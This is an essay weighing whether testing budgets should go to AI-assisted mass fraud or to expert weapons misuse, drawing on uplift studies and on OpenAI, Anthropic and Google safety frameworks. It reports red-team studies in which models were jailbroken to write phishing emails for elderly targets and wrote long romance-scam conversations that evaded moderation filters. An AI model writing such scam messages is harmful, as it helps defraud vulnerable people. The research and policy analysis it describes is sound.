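# AI-Assisted Mass Fraud and Expert Weapons Misuse: Which Needs More Testing?

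## What uplift means and how the two kinds of misuse differ

Generative AI, which can write text, hold conversations and imitate voices, is useful to criminals for much the same reasons it is useful to everyone else. Some can use it for mass fraud, which means trying to deceive very large numbers of people for money, with each attempt requiring little rare skill. Others might use it for expert misuse, which means causing harm that normally requires rare expertise, mainly through attacks with biological or chemical weapons. Mass fraud happens every day, and victims in the United States alone report losing billions of dollars a year to it. Biological and chemical attacks are very rare, but a single successful one could kill thousands of people or more.

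A company about to release a new model, or a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, might have a fixed budget for testing how people could misuse the model. The money could pay for sending harmless imitation scams to volunteers, or for watching untrained people attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, but it won't cover everything. Studies with human subjects can take months, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, while new models arrive much faster. Because a model may add nothing even to a terrible danger, the tester has to know how much it adds to each one to divide the budget sensibly.

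### Three common scams

A phishing message is disguised as one from a bank, an employer or a delivery company to get the recipient to click a link, pay a fake bill or hand over a password. In ordinary phishing, the same message goes to thousands of addresses. Spear phishing messages are each tailored to one recipient, with details of that person's job or colleagues, and have traditionally taken far more time to prepare.

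Romance-baiting is slower. The scammer makes contact, perhaps on a dating app or with a text that seems meant for someone else, and spends weeks building a friendship or romance before bringing up an investment. The investment is fake, and the victim often finds this out when trying to withdraw the money.

In voice impersonation, a caller pretends to be someone such as a grandchild in trouble or a manager who needs an urgent transfer. Callers have tried this for decades with only acting and a poor phone connection to help them. Voice cloning, which produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, gives them a much closer imitation.

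### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better, cheaper or faster someone does a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. As a subtraction:

uplift = outcome with AI − outcome without AI

The last term is the baseline, which includes search engines, textbooks, existing software and any help the person could hire. These count because, as Goldstein and Sastry (2024) explain in *The PPOu Framework*, a model that can reliably produce instructions for a biological weapon is of little extra use to an attacker if a simple Google search can too. They add that cost, reliability and ease of use also matter, because an offender has no reason to switch to an expensive, unreliable tool that does the job no better than the old one.

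The same chatbot emails can give a scammer different amounts of uplift, depending on what he could have done without them. Suppose he sends 10,000 emails written by a chatbot, and 12 people pay. If he would have caught 2 people by writing the emails himself in poor English, the uplift is 10 victims. If he could have copied a polished template from a criminal forum and caught 9, the uplift is 3. If he could have hired a fluent writer and caught 12, the chatbot added no victims and only saved him the writer's fee.

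In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had an unreleased model and others had only internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases, 26% of the nuclear, 68% of the radiological and 69% of the chemical, all above the researchers' 10% threshold. But when the researchers compared the assisted plans with the unassisted ones, only the radiological plans showed what they called material uplift. A tester who looked only at the model's performance would therefore have flagged all four categories instead of just the radiological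 one.

An improvement counted as "material" there only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. A domain that didn't meet this standard could still have shown some uplift, and the operational side of the chemical plans did improve when people revised them. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans. Amazon later changed the model, and it stayed below the thresholds when retested.

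A test task can also be too easy for uplift to show. In the pilot study described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most volunteers without AI completed the laboratory protocol. Even a very capable model would have had little room to help, so the result is little evidence of how much AI would help with harder work.

Companies also use baselines from different years. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way, so the year may change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses a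 world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its example baseline for the most advanced weapons work.

A fixed baseline, even an old one, reveals gradual increases in risk that comparing each model with the last would miss. Suppose that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but by the fifth the total increase is ten points. However, a fixed baseline exaggerates what a company would achieve by withholding one model if rivals already offer the same help, or if an open-weight model does (one whose parameters anyone can download, so that its maker cannot monitor or recall it). A tester who wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger should use the old baseline, and a tester deciding whether to release a particular model should also compare it with today's alternatives.

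People in the field do not use the word "uplift" consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, harmful or not, while the UK institute ties uplift studies to what bad actors could do in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses the term and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. AI may also hinder an offender, although the word implies that it helps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes estimates, made by language models standing in for experts, in which AI occasionally sets an attacker back because using the tool adds difficulties of its own.

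There is also no agreement on how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a figure. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, instead of taking the difference. For the invented scammer, the ratio is 6, about 1.3 or exactly 1, depending on the baseline. If the person could not have done the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning sign in itself.

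The ratio is easy to read and works across very different tasks, but it is a poor guide to dividing a budget between fraud and weapons because it doesn't account for the scale of each activity. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety tester. A model that made every scammer 20% more productive would score 1.2 and easily pass a test with that threshold, even though 20% more fraud would cost victims an enormous amount of money.

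### Knowledge, labour and quality

A model can help an offender by supplying know-how that he lacked and could not easily have found elsewhere. It can save labour, so that he makes more attempts in a day or needs fewer accomplices. It can also improve the quality of each attempt, for example by turning an email full of mistakes into faultless Japanese. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction for hacking, between "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

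AI helps fraudsters mostly by saving labour and improving the quality of their work. Lying to strangers doesn't take specialist knowledge, but it does take time, and a romance scammer can keep up only so many conversations at once. Someone planning a biological or chemical attack is more likely to lack knowledge, including the practical judgement to notice when work has gone wrong and see why. But a chatbot may also teach a novice fraudster how a particular bank talks to its customers, or just save a trained chemist hours of reading.

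This difference affects which test to use. Testing what a model knows can reveal something about weapons risk, but it would find almost nothing wrong with a model that was ideal for fraud, because the fraudster already knows what he needs to know. To measure how much the model helps him, a tester has to record the cost and time of each attempt, or how real people respond to it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone (with web search), the AI working alone, and the two together. The AI-alone condition may matter most for fraud, because a system that can run a whole conversation unaided replaces the scammer's labour.

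### Attempts, success and harm

Uplift on a task is not yet harm. The usual way to get from one to the other is to multiply:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk research group SaferAI, uses a version of this formula. It splits the attempts into the number of offenders and the number of tries each makes in a year, because AI may both attract people who would not otherwise have tried and let existing offenders try more often. It estimates every factor for a world with little or no AI and for a world with it. Its figures concern hacking, but the same arithmetic applies here. The numbers below are invented.

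| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam without AI | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Scam with AI | 3,000,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Weapons plot without AI | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 deaths | 2 deaths |
| Weapons plot with AI | 0.4 | 1 in 200 | 10,000 deaths | 20 deaths |

In the scam rows, AI mainly increases the number of attempts. Cheaper labour triples the attempts, and better messages multiply the chance of success by 1.5. The loss per victim is unchanged, although a more patient and convincing scammer might raise that too. In the weapons rows, most of the change comes from a higher chance of success, and a smaller part comes from people who would never have made an attempt without AI's help. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in two of them can produce a large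 combined increase.

The table also shows why the evidence on the two dangers looks different. The scammer's victims rise from 100 a year to 450, an increase somebody would notice. Successful attacks with the weapon rise tenfold, from one every 5,000 years to one every 500, but they would still be too rare for crime records to show the increase.

The chance that a weapons plot succeeds is itself a product of the chances at each stage, because failure at any stage ends the plot. With five stages and a 30% chance at each, the plot succeeds about once in 400 tries. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance triples but is still below 1%. A striking result on a single task may therefore overstate the danger if the other stages remain hard, or understate it if that task was the main obstacle. Murray and colleagues break the sequence into steps partly to find the bottleneck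 and decide where another evaluation would reduce the uncertainty most. Scams also have stages, from getting a reply to collecting the money.

### Criminal firms, novices and experts

Some scammers are lone amateurs, but large organised groups run much of the business. Romance-baiting in particular has grown into an industry, with compounds in Southeast Asia where hundreds of people work in shifts from prepared scripts. Some of these workers are trafficking victims who cannot leave. Such a group already has translators, web designers and people who move the money, so its baseline is high, and AI mainly offers it a smaller wage bill or more conversations per worker. An amateur has none of these resources and may gain more in quality. A test that recruits students to play the scammer measures the amateur's uplift. That uplift could be large, but the organised groups, which have far more victims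 between them, could gain something quite different.

"Expert misuse" needs a similar correction, because the name refers to the skill that the harm normally demands, not to the person who commits it. On the novice pathway, AI brings someone with limited training closer to what only a specialist could do before. On the expert pathway, it helps people who are already skilled to go further. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help to people with a basic technical background in making known biological or chemical threats. A model can reach the higher "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the work with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. Anthropic likewise separates help for people with something like an undergraduate science degree from help for a well-funded team. The threshold for the team is whether the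 model could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to hire.

The two pathways change different terms of the formula. Help for novices increases the number of people who could make a serious attempt and their chances of success. Help for experts may change both only slightly, but it can raise the harm per success. Anthropic's threshold for expert teams concerns weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of Covid-19. Evidence about one pathway therefore does not settle the other. For instance, Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed degree in the relevant science, so their finding of no material biological uplift does not show how much the same model would have helped a trained microbiologist.

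Hacking has features of both mass fraud and expert misuse. Criminals carry out much of it in bulk with ready-made tools, while the hardest attacks have required rare skill, though that requirement is now weakening. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the company's Astra model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

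## The case for testing weapons misuse first

One way to divide a testing budget is to start with whatever could do the most damage in a single event, which puts weapons misuse first and leaves the remainder for fraud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test their models on roughly this principle, although none of the big developers states it so bluntly. Their published rules contain most of the argument for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude".

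### Why severity might come first

The argument starts with how many people one successful attack could kill. OpenAI estimates that a new biological agent as dangerous as those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its top class could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few defences against it. By contrast, a successful scam takes money from one person or company.

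Actual attacks by individuals and small groups have killed far fewer people than that. The two best-known, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, together killed fewer than 20. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its sarin was impure. A sceptic can argue from this that mass death is much harder to cause than the estimates imply. People who would test weapons first can reply that a lack of skill kept the toll down, and that a model might supply that skill.

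The harm would also be impossible to undo. A contagious pathogen goes on spreading after the police have arrested whoever released it. With fraud, a bank can sometimes stop or refund a transfer, and a warning based on the first thousand victims can protect the next thousand. This may not help someone who has already lost a pension, but it gives society a chance to correct its mistakes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues for strong protection for models that could help with weapons because defences against some of these attacks are hard to build. For models that could manipulate people, it argues against very costly security because the harm would come more slowly and social defences could work.

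Then there is the shortage of past cases. Suppose that attacks happen independently, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

e^(−rT)

which falls below 5% only when rT is greater than about 3. Four years without an attack would therefore rule out, at the usual 95% standard, only rates above three attacks every four years. They would reveal almost nothing about whether AI had raised the rate from one attack a century to one a decade, although that would be a tenfold increase. OpenAI makes the same point without the arithmetic: experience with earlier models is useful for existing risks, but a new risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened.

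The last premise concerns open-weight models. If a company finds criminals misusing a model on its own servers, it can tighten the filters the same day, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. Google warns that releasing a model's weights (its numerical parameters) may let others remove its safeguards and use any dangerous ability it has. Thieves who copied the weights of a private model could do the same.

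This premise favours testing weapons misuse first only when combined with the irreversibility of the harm, because scammers can download the model too. Banks and telephone companies can still limit the damage if a company releases an open-weight model that turns out to be very good at fraud. But if the model is very good at helping with biological weapons, the first clear evidence of the mistake may be an attack.

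Supporters of this view therefore conclude that somebody must produce the evidence before release. OpenAI's rules follow this logic. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since criminals may later find ways to get more out of it. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards even during development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold.

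Competition weakens the argument somewhat, since holding a model back achieves little if rivals already offer the same help. All three companies allow for this. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change publicly, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release adds much risk. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

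### What the companies track

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Despite the rewrite that Constantin reported, OpenAI was still applying this version on September 1, when it classified Astra. It has three tracked categories, which OpenAI tests for at every major release: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To join them, a risk has to meet five criteria:

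- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** thousands of people could die or be gravely injured, or the economy could lose hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the outcome was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that offender with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once it is under way.

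On a plain reading, AI-assisted fraud could meet three of these criteria. The causal path is obvious, researchers can measure how people respond to a scam, and a large enough fall in the cost of deceiving someone would count as new. Fraud fits the other two less well. Its losses build up gradually, so banks, police and the public can react along the way. It is also harder to reach the severity threshold, since at a hypothetical loss of $5,000 per victim, it would take 40 million victims to reach $200 billion.

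OpenAI also prioritizes among weapons by severity. It concentrates on biological tests, and treats their results as indicators for chemical weapons too, because biological attacks could be worse than chemical ones.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for help given to people with basic technical training and one for help given to expert teams. The other two cover AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them and AI that could automate the work of top research teams. No threshold covers fraud, or hacking as such. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as those of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without giving a number of deaths or dollars, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. At the lower weapons threshold,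 it commits to specific protections, including filters that resist attempts to get round them, controls on which trusted users may bypass those filters, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

Google's framework, last revised in April 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks of AI that accelerates AI research or escapes human control. Google sets its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, where a model could add to expected harm "at severe scale", but it doesn't put a figure on "severe". Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, Google has to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

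The April revision also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Fraud could have fit there, but Google has so far created levels in it only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. It may add others.

New laws have given OpenAI a second set of rules, with a much lower threshold for severe harm. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

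| Rules | Misuse covered | Harm that counts | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Outside the framework |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Listed, but left mainly to monitoring after release |
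| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | "Catastrophic", with no figure | No threshold |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | "Severe", with no figure | Exploratory threshold |

With the lower bar, the size of the losses is no longer the main obstacle for fraud. At the same hypothetical loss of $5,000 per victim, 200,000 victims would bring the total to $1 billion, which is quite conceivable for a criminal industry. But the losses must also come from a single incident, and 200,000 thefts by dozens of gangs over a year would hardly count as one. A company could perhaps treat one gang's campaign as an incident, though it would still have to show that the gang took $1 billion and that the model materially contributed.

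The comparison therefore depends heavily on what counts as one event. If a pathogen kills 1,000 people, everyone counts one event with 1,000 deaths. If a chatbot helps criminals rob 1,000 people, the usual count is 1,000 events with one victim each, even though the same model was involved every time. This makes sense for someone planning an emergency response, since hospitals can cope with many small incidents more easily than with a huge one, but it makes less sense for someone who wants to know how much harm a model causes in total.

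### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

Persuasion is the ability closest to fraud in any of these rules. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the earlier rules, according to Fortune (2025), the company would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, so a further rise could have blocked a release.

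OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where content came from. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures are mostly about politics. Testing whether a model can change someone's vote doesn't show whether it can steal their money, but the skills overlap, and OpenAI no longer had a tracked category for either.

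Fortune reported that some specialists praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried about the revision.

Google did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company kept the threshold in the 2026 version but still calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

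In one such design, which Google DeepMind (2026) published in March, researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to one of two conditions with AI. The two AI conditions differ in how explicitly the researchers steer the model. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and observe what participants do. A study like this could be adapted to scams fairly easily because it has a baseline without AI and records behaviour as well as opinions.

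Google's wording might already cover fraud. A chatbot that persuaded large numbers of people to hand over their savings would be changing their beliefs and behaviour. Google would have to count those decisions as a high-stakes context and the combined losses as severe, but unlike the billion-dollar test, its threshold doesn't require the harm to come from one incident.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also includes harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI covers all four in its legal framework. Its description of manipulation refers to the strategic distortion of human behaviour. The examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns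 to sway public opinion, and don't include fraud.

The code has also not brought back the kind of testing that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. It has set no levels of manipulative ability comparable to those for weapons and hacking, and believes that monitoring models after release may be better than testing them beforehand.

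### Rules, monitoring and bans for fraud

All three companies forbid fraud in their terms of use, even though their safety frameworks leave it out. Anthropic says it addresses concerns outside its catastrophic-risk policy through its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI says its wider safeguards cover many harms below the severity bar, and it monitors its products for misuse. Google has responsibility practices separate from its framework. A company can train a model to refuse requests for scams, run software that flags suspicious use, have staff investigate, and close the accounts responsible.

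Monitoring for misuse and closing accounts works better against fraud than it would against weapons misuse. A gang that runs thousands of conversations through a company's chatbot gives the company thousands of chances to notice, and closing the account even after the thousandth conversation still protects later victims. Someone planning a biological attack may ask only a few revealing questions, and there may be no second attack to learn from.

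But monitoring has gaps. Some people will have lost money before the company acts, and the gang can open new accounts or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The number of closed accounts also doesn't measure uplift, since a company could ban 500 scammers without learning whether its model had doubled their income or only fixed the spelling in their messages.

### Does a severe danger make a test worth running?

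Even when a danger is enormous, another test of it may be a waste of money if the result is unlikely to change what a company does. Suppose a company already treats its model as able to help a novice with biological weapons and has put the required protections in place. If it pays for one more biology test and the model does well, the protections stay. If the model does badly, the company will probably keep them anyway, because earlier tests suggested that the model could help.

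OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem in its legal framework. The company explains that failing some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached it. Such a test is most useful while models still fail it. As models improve and nearly all of them pass, the test becomes less able to distinguish a model that knows a lot of biology from one that would make an attack more likely.

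In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares an offender's resources to a ladder and the point at which an attack becomes feasible to a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials and access. AI may add several rungs and still leave the offender far below the gate. The gate's height represents how difficult the attack is, which is separate from how much harm it would do. A tester who knows only that an attack would be terrible therefore doesn't know whether the model brings anyone close to carrying it out. Musheno wants each test to specify the offender, their existing resources, the obstacle that AI weakens and the obstacles that remain.

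The companies can reply that they don't rely on severity alone. OpenAI's criteria also require a plausible route to harm and a way to measure it. For example, few dangers are more severe than nuclear weapons, but OpenAI puts them in a secondary research category, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, the physical barriers are high, and outsiders can't fully study the subject.

Supporters of testing weapons misuse first can also say that a weak test is a reason to build a better one. OpenAI's framework provides for more expensive "deep dives", including laboratory studies and assessments by outside experts, when automated tests are not enough. In the meantime, a company can act on its doubts, as OpenAI has done by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which evaluations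 will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. Both policies rest on the idea that missing safeguards are a worse mistake than unnecessary ones, which cost money and frustrate legitimate scientists, because missing safeguards could lead to thousands of deaths.

This is a good answer when nobody knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is less convincing once a company has assumed that the model has crossed it and added the protections, because another test of the same threshold can then change the decision only by showing that the protections were unnecessary. The money would do more good if spent on testing whether the protections work, or whether the model has reached the higher threshold for helping experts.

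## The case for testing fraud more, and the case for relying on other defences

If testers rank dangers by how many people a single event could kill, fraud will nearly always come last. Several researchers who study scams think this ranking is a mistake, because fraud is already doing harm and good tests could reduce it. Other critics doubt that testing models is the best way to deal with either danger, because banks, websites, police and health agencies can act no matter which model a criminal uses.

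### Why fraud researchers want more tests

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 or over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. These figures cover all online fraud, but criminals are using AI for some of it. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, quotes OpenAI's account of a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to pose as lovers, investment experts and police officers, and to forge passports and legal notices.

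Heiding and Lermen argue that AI removes old limits on fraudsters. A gang can write fluently in languages its members don't speak, keep up a conversation for weeks, and defeat filters that look for known text by sending every target a different email.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't unusual in leaving fraud out of their safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers' frameworks concentrate on weapons, advanced hacking and AI that acts on its own, while a minority add subjects such as discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. The same set of checks could easily cover both fraud and weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, lists both among the misuse that auditors should examine.

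A useful independent study of scams can cost very little. In a 2025 request on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, Heiding and Lermen asked for $20,000 to extend their phishing tests with older people. The project's only outside funding in the previous year was a $4,000 grant. One project's budget is weak evidence about the whole field, however.

Fraud is also much easier to study on real people than weapons misuse is. No ethics board would let volunteers try to make a dangerous pathogen, but one let Heiding and Lermen send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. The volunteers had agreed to a study of emails without knowing that it involved phishing, and 11% of them clicked on a link. Those who clicked were immediately shown a page that explained the study, and several people said they were glad of the lesson.

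A romance scam is harder to imitate safely, because the deception is longer and more personal. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could win the trust such a scam needs. They stopped after seven days and asked participants to install a harmless app instead of investing money. Software searched the messages for signs of distress, and a researcher read them twice a day. The team had a plan for pausing the chats and referring people to counselling, but never needed it.

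Such precautions make the results less realistic. Someone who installs a free app for a new friend may still refuse to send that friend their savings. But the study at least observed people's behaviour, whereas most weapons tests have to stop at plans, answers or harmless laboratory work.

### Scams that look like friendship

Gressel and his colleagues also argue that developers have built their safeguards for the wrong kind of conversation. In one division of a scam compound in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, they found that 87% worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. Senior staff took over to ask for money. Most of the labour therefore goes into friendly chat, which gives a model no obvious reason to refuse.

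To test whether filters would detect these early stages, the researchers had a model write 250 week-long conversations covering them, then ran the conversations through three filters that OpenAI, Google and Meta offer to software developers. None of the filters correctly flagged a single conversation. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classed a teasing remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's filter, by contrast, caught 97.6% of a set of imitation tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency.

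The conversations were artificial, and a company can see patterns that a filter that checks one message at a time can't, such as an account courting 50 people at once. Even so, Meta's results fit the researchers' explanation well, because the same filter worked when the scam sounded like a scam but failed when it sounded like a message from a new friend.

In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, says a gang could use a chatbot for the long friendly stage and have a person take over at the end, which would bypass the developer's safeguards completely. Anthropic replied that the team had used a Claude model from early 2025 that is no longer available. It has since added new fraud detection and a romance-scam test that it runs before every launch, and Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the simulated conversations.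 The researchers answered that this figure probably refers to whole scams, including the appeal for an investment. If they are right, a model could score very well on the test and still do most of a scammer's work.

### What capability tests leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who work at the technology company Cisco, criticise testing more generally in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, a paper about hacking and phishing. They point out that a normal risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, covers only the hazard and part of the frequency. It doesn't show whether criminals will bother to use the model, which depends on whether the model cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, needs little skill and gets past existing defences.

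They show the difference with their own test. Three leading models of the time complied with at least 90% of 100 realistic requests for technical help that a hacker might make, and got between a third and just over half of them right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, lower than the scores alone might suggest, because the models sped up familiar techniques for people who already had some skill, without making attacks much cheaper or more numerous.

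By the same reasoning, fraud may be more harmful than its test scores indicate, since a model that writes a million friendly messages for almost nothing could do great harm. For this reason, Lukošiūtė and Swanda want testers to include economic measures.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda only partly support the case for fraud research, though, because they doubt that AI-written phishing matters much. Writing the email may never have been the hard part of phishing. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a study of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong thing. They also warn that researchers can spend years on a threat that criminals ignore. More than 7,700 papers deal with images altered to fool AI classifiers, but they know of no documented case in which an attacker used the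 mathematical technique behind these images to do harm in a working system.

### How supporters of weapons testing can reply

People who would test weapons first can accept most of this and still put weapons first. Billions of dollars in losses show that fraud is a huge problem, but they don't measure how much AI helps fraudsters. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, found that 88.5% of the responses from 14 text models gave a fraudster little he could use directly. The few responses that gave serious help came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. On that evidence, spending money on safeguards would do more good than measuring again what models can do.

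Fraud researchers can fairly answer that the institute scored the help a model gave to a person planning a fraud, and didn't include voices or images. Gressel and Mirsky worry about a model that itself talks to the victim.

Supporters of weapons testing can also point out that developers do test for fraud. Examples include Anthropic's romance-scam test and MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reported MakeMePay results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It is therefore more accurate to complain that the tests cover too little of the scam, or that their results don't delay a release, than to complain that fraud goes untested.

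Their best reply is still that fraud leaves evidence even if nobody tests for it, while the first evidence of weapons misuse could be an attack. Testing for weapons misuse also isn't good enough to give up any funding. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met a common set of standards for reporting chemical and biological tests.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss a related objection to their argument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. They accept that their method will miss things, but say that limited resources force a choice. The early-warning argument doesn't clearly favour testing for weapons misuse either, because it is just as good a reason to test whether a model can run a whole scam before gangs start using it that way.

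### Defences outside the model

One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired physician aged 85, told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The bank didn't need to know whether AI had written the messages, or which company's AI it was.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want society to rely much more on this general kind of protection. They announce STABL, a non-profit research group, and call for "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment, or making models behave as intended, is only one part. They consider resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected part. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, training some of them to refuse or trying to keep them out of the wrong hands can't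 be enough.

Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already applied this thinking to phishing in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), where they wrote that "phishing emails are just regular emails". A message about an urgent deadline may be innocent, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They would rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

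They argue similarly that, for biological weapons, much of the information is already online and the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. A model that refused every question that might help with an attack would have to refuse most questions about bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people can misuse any model. They would still test models, but to learn what attackers have newly become able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They would have outsiders run these tests. A developer that discovers a misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it may prefer not to look for one.

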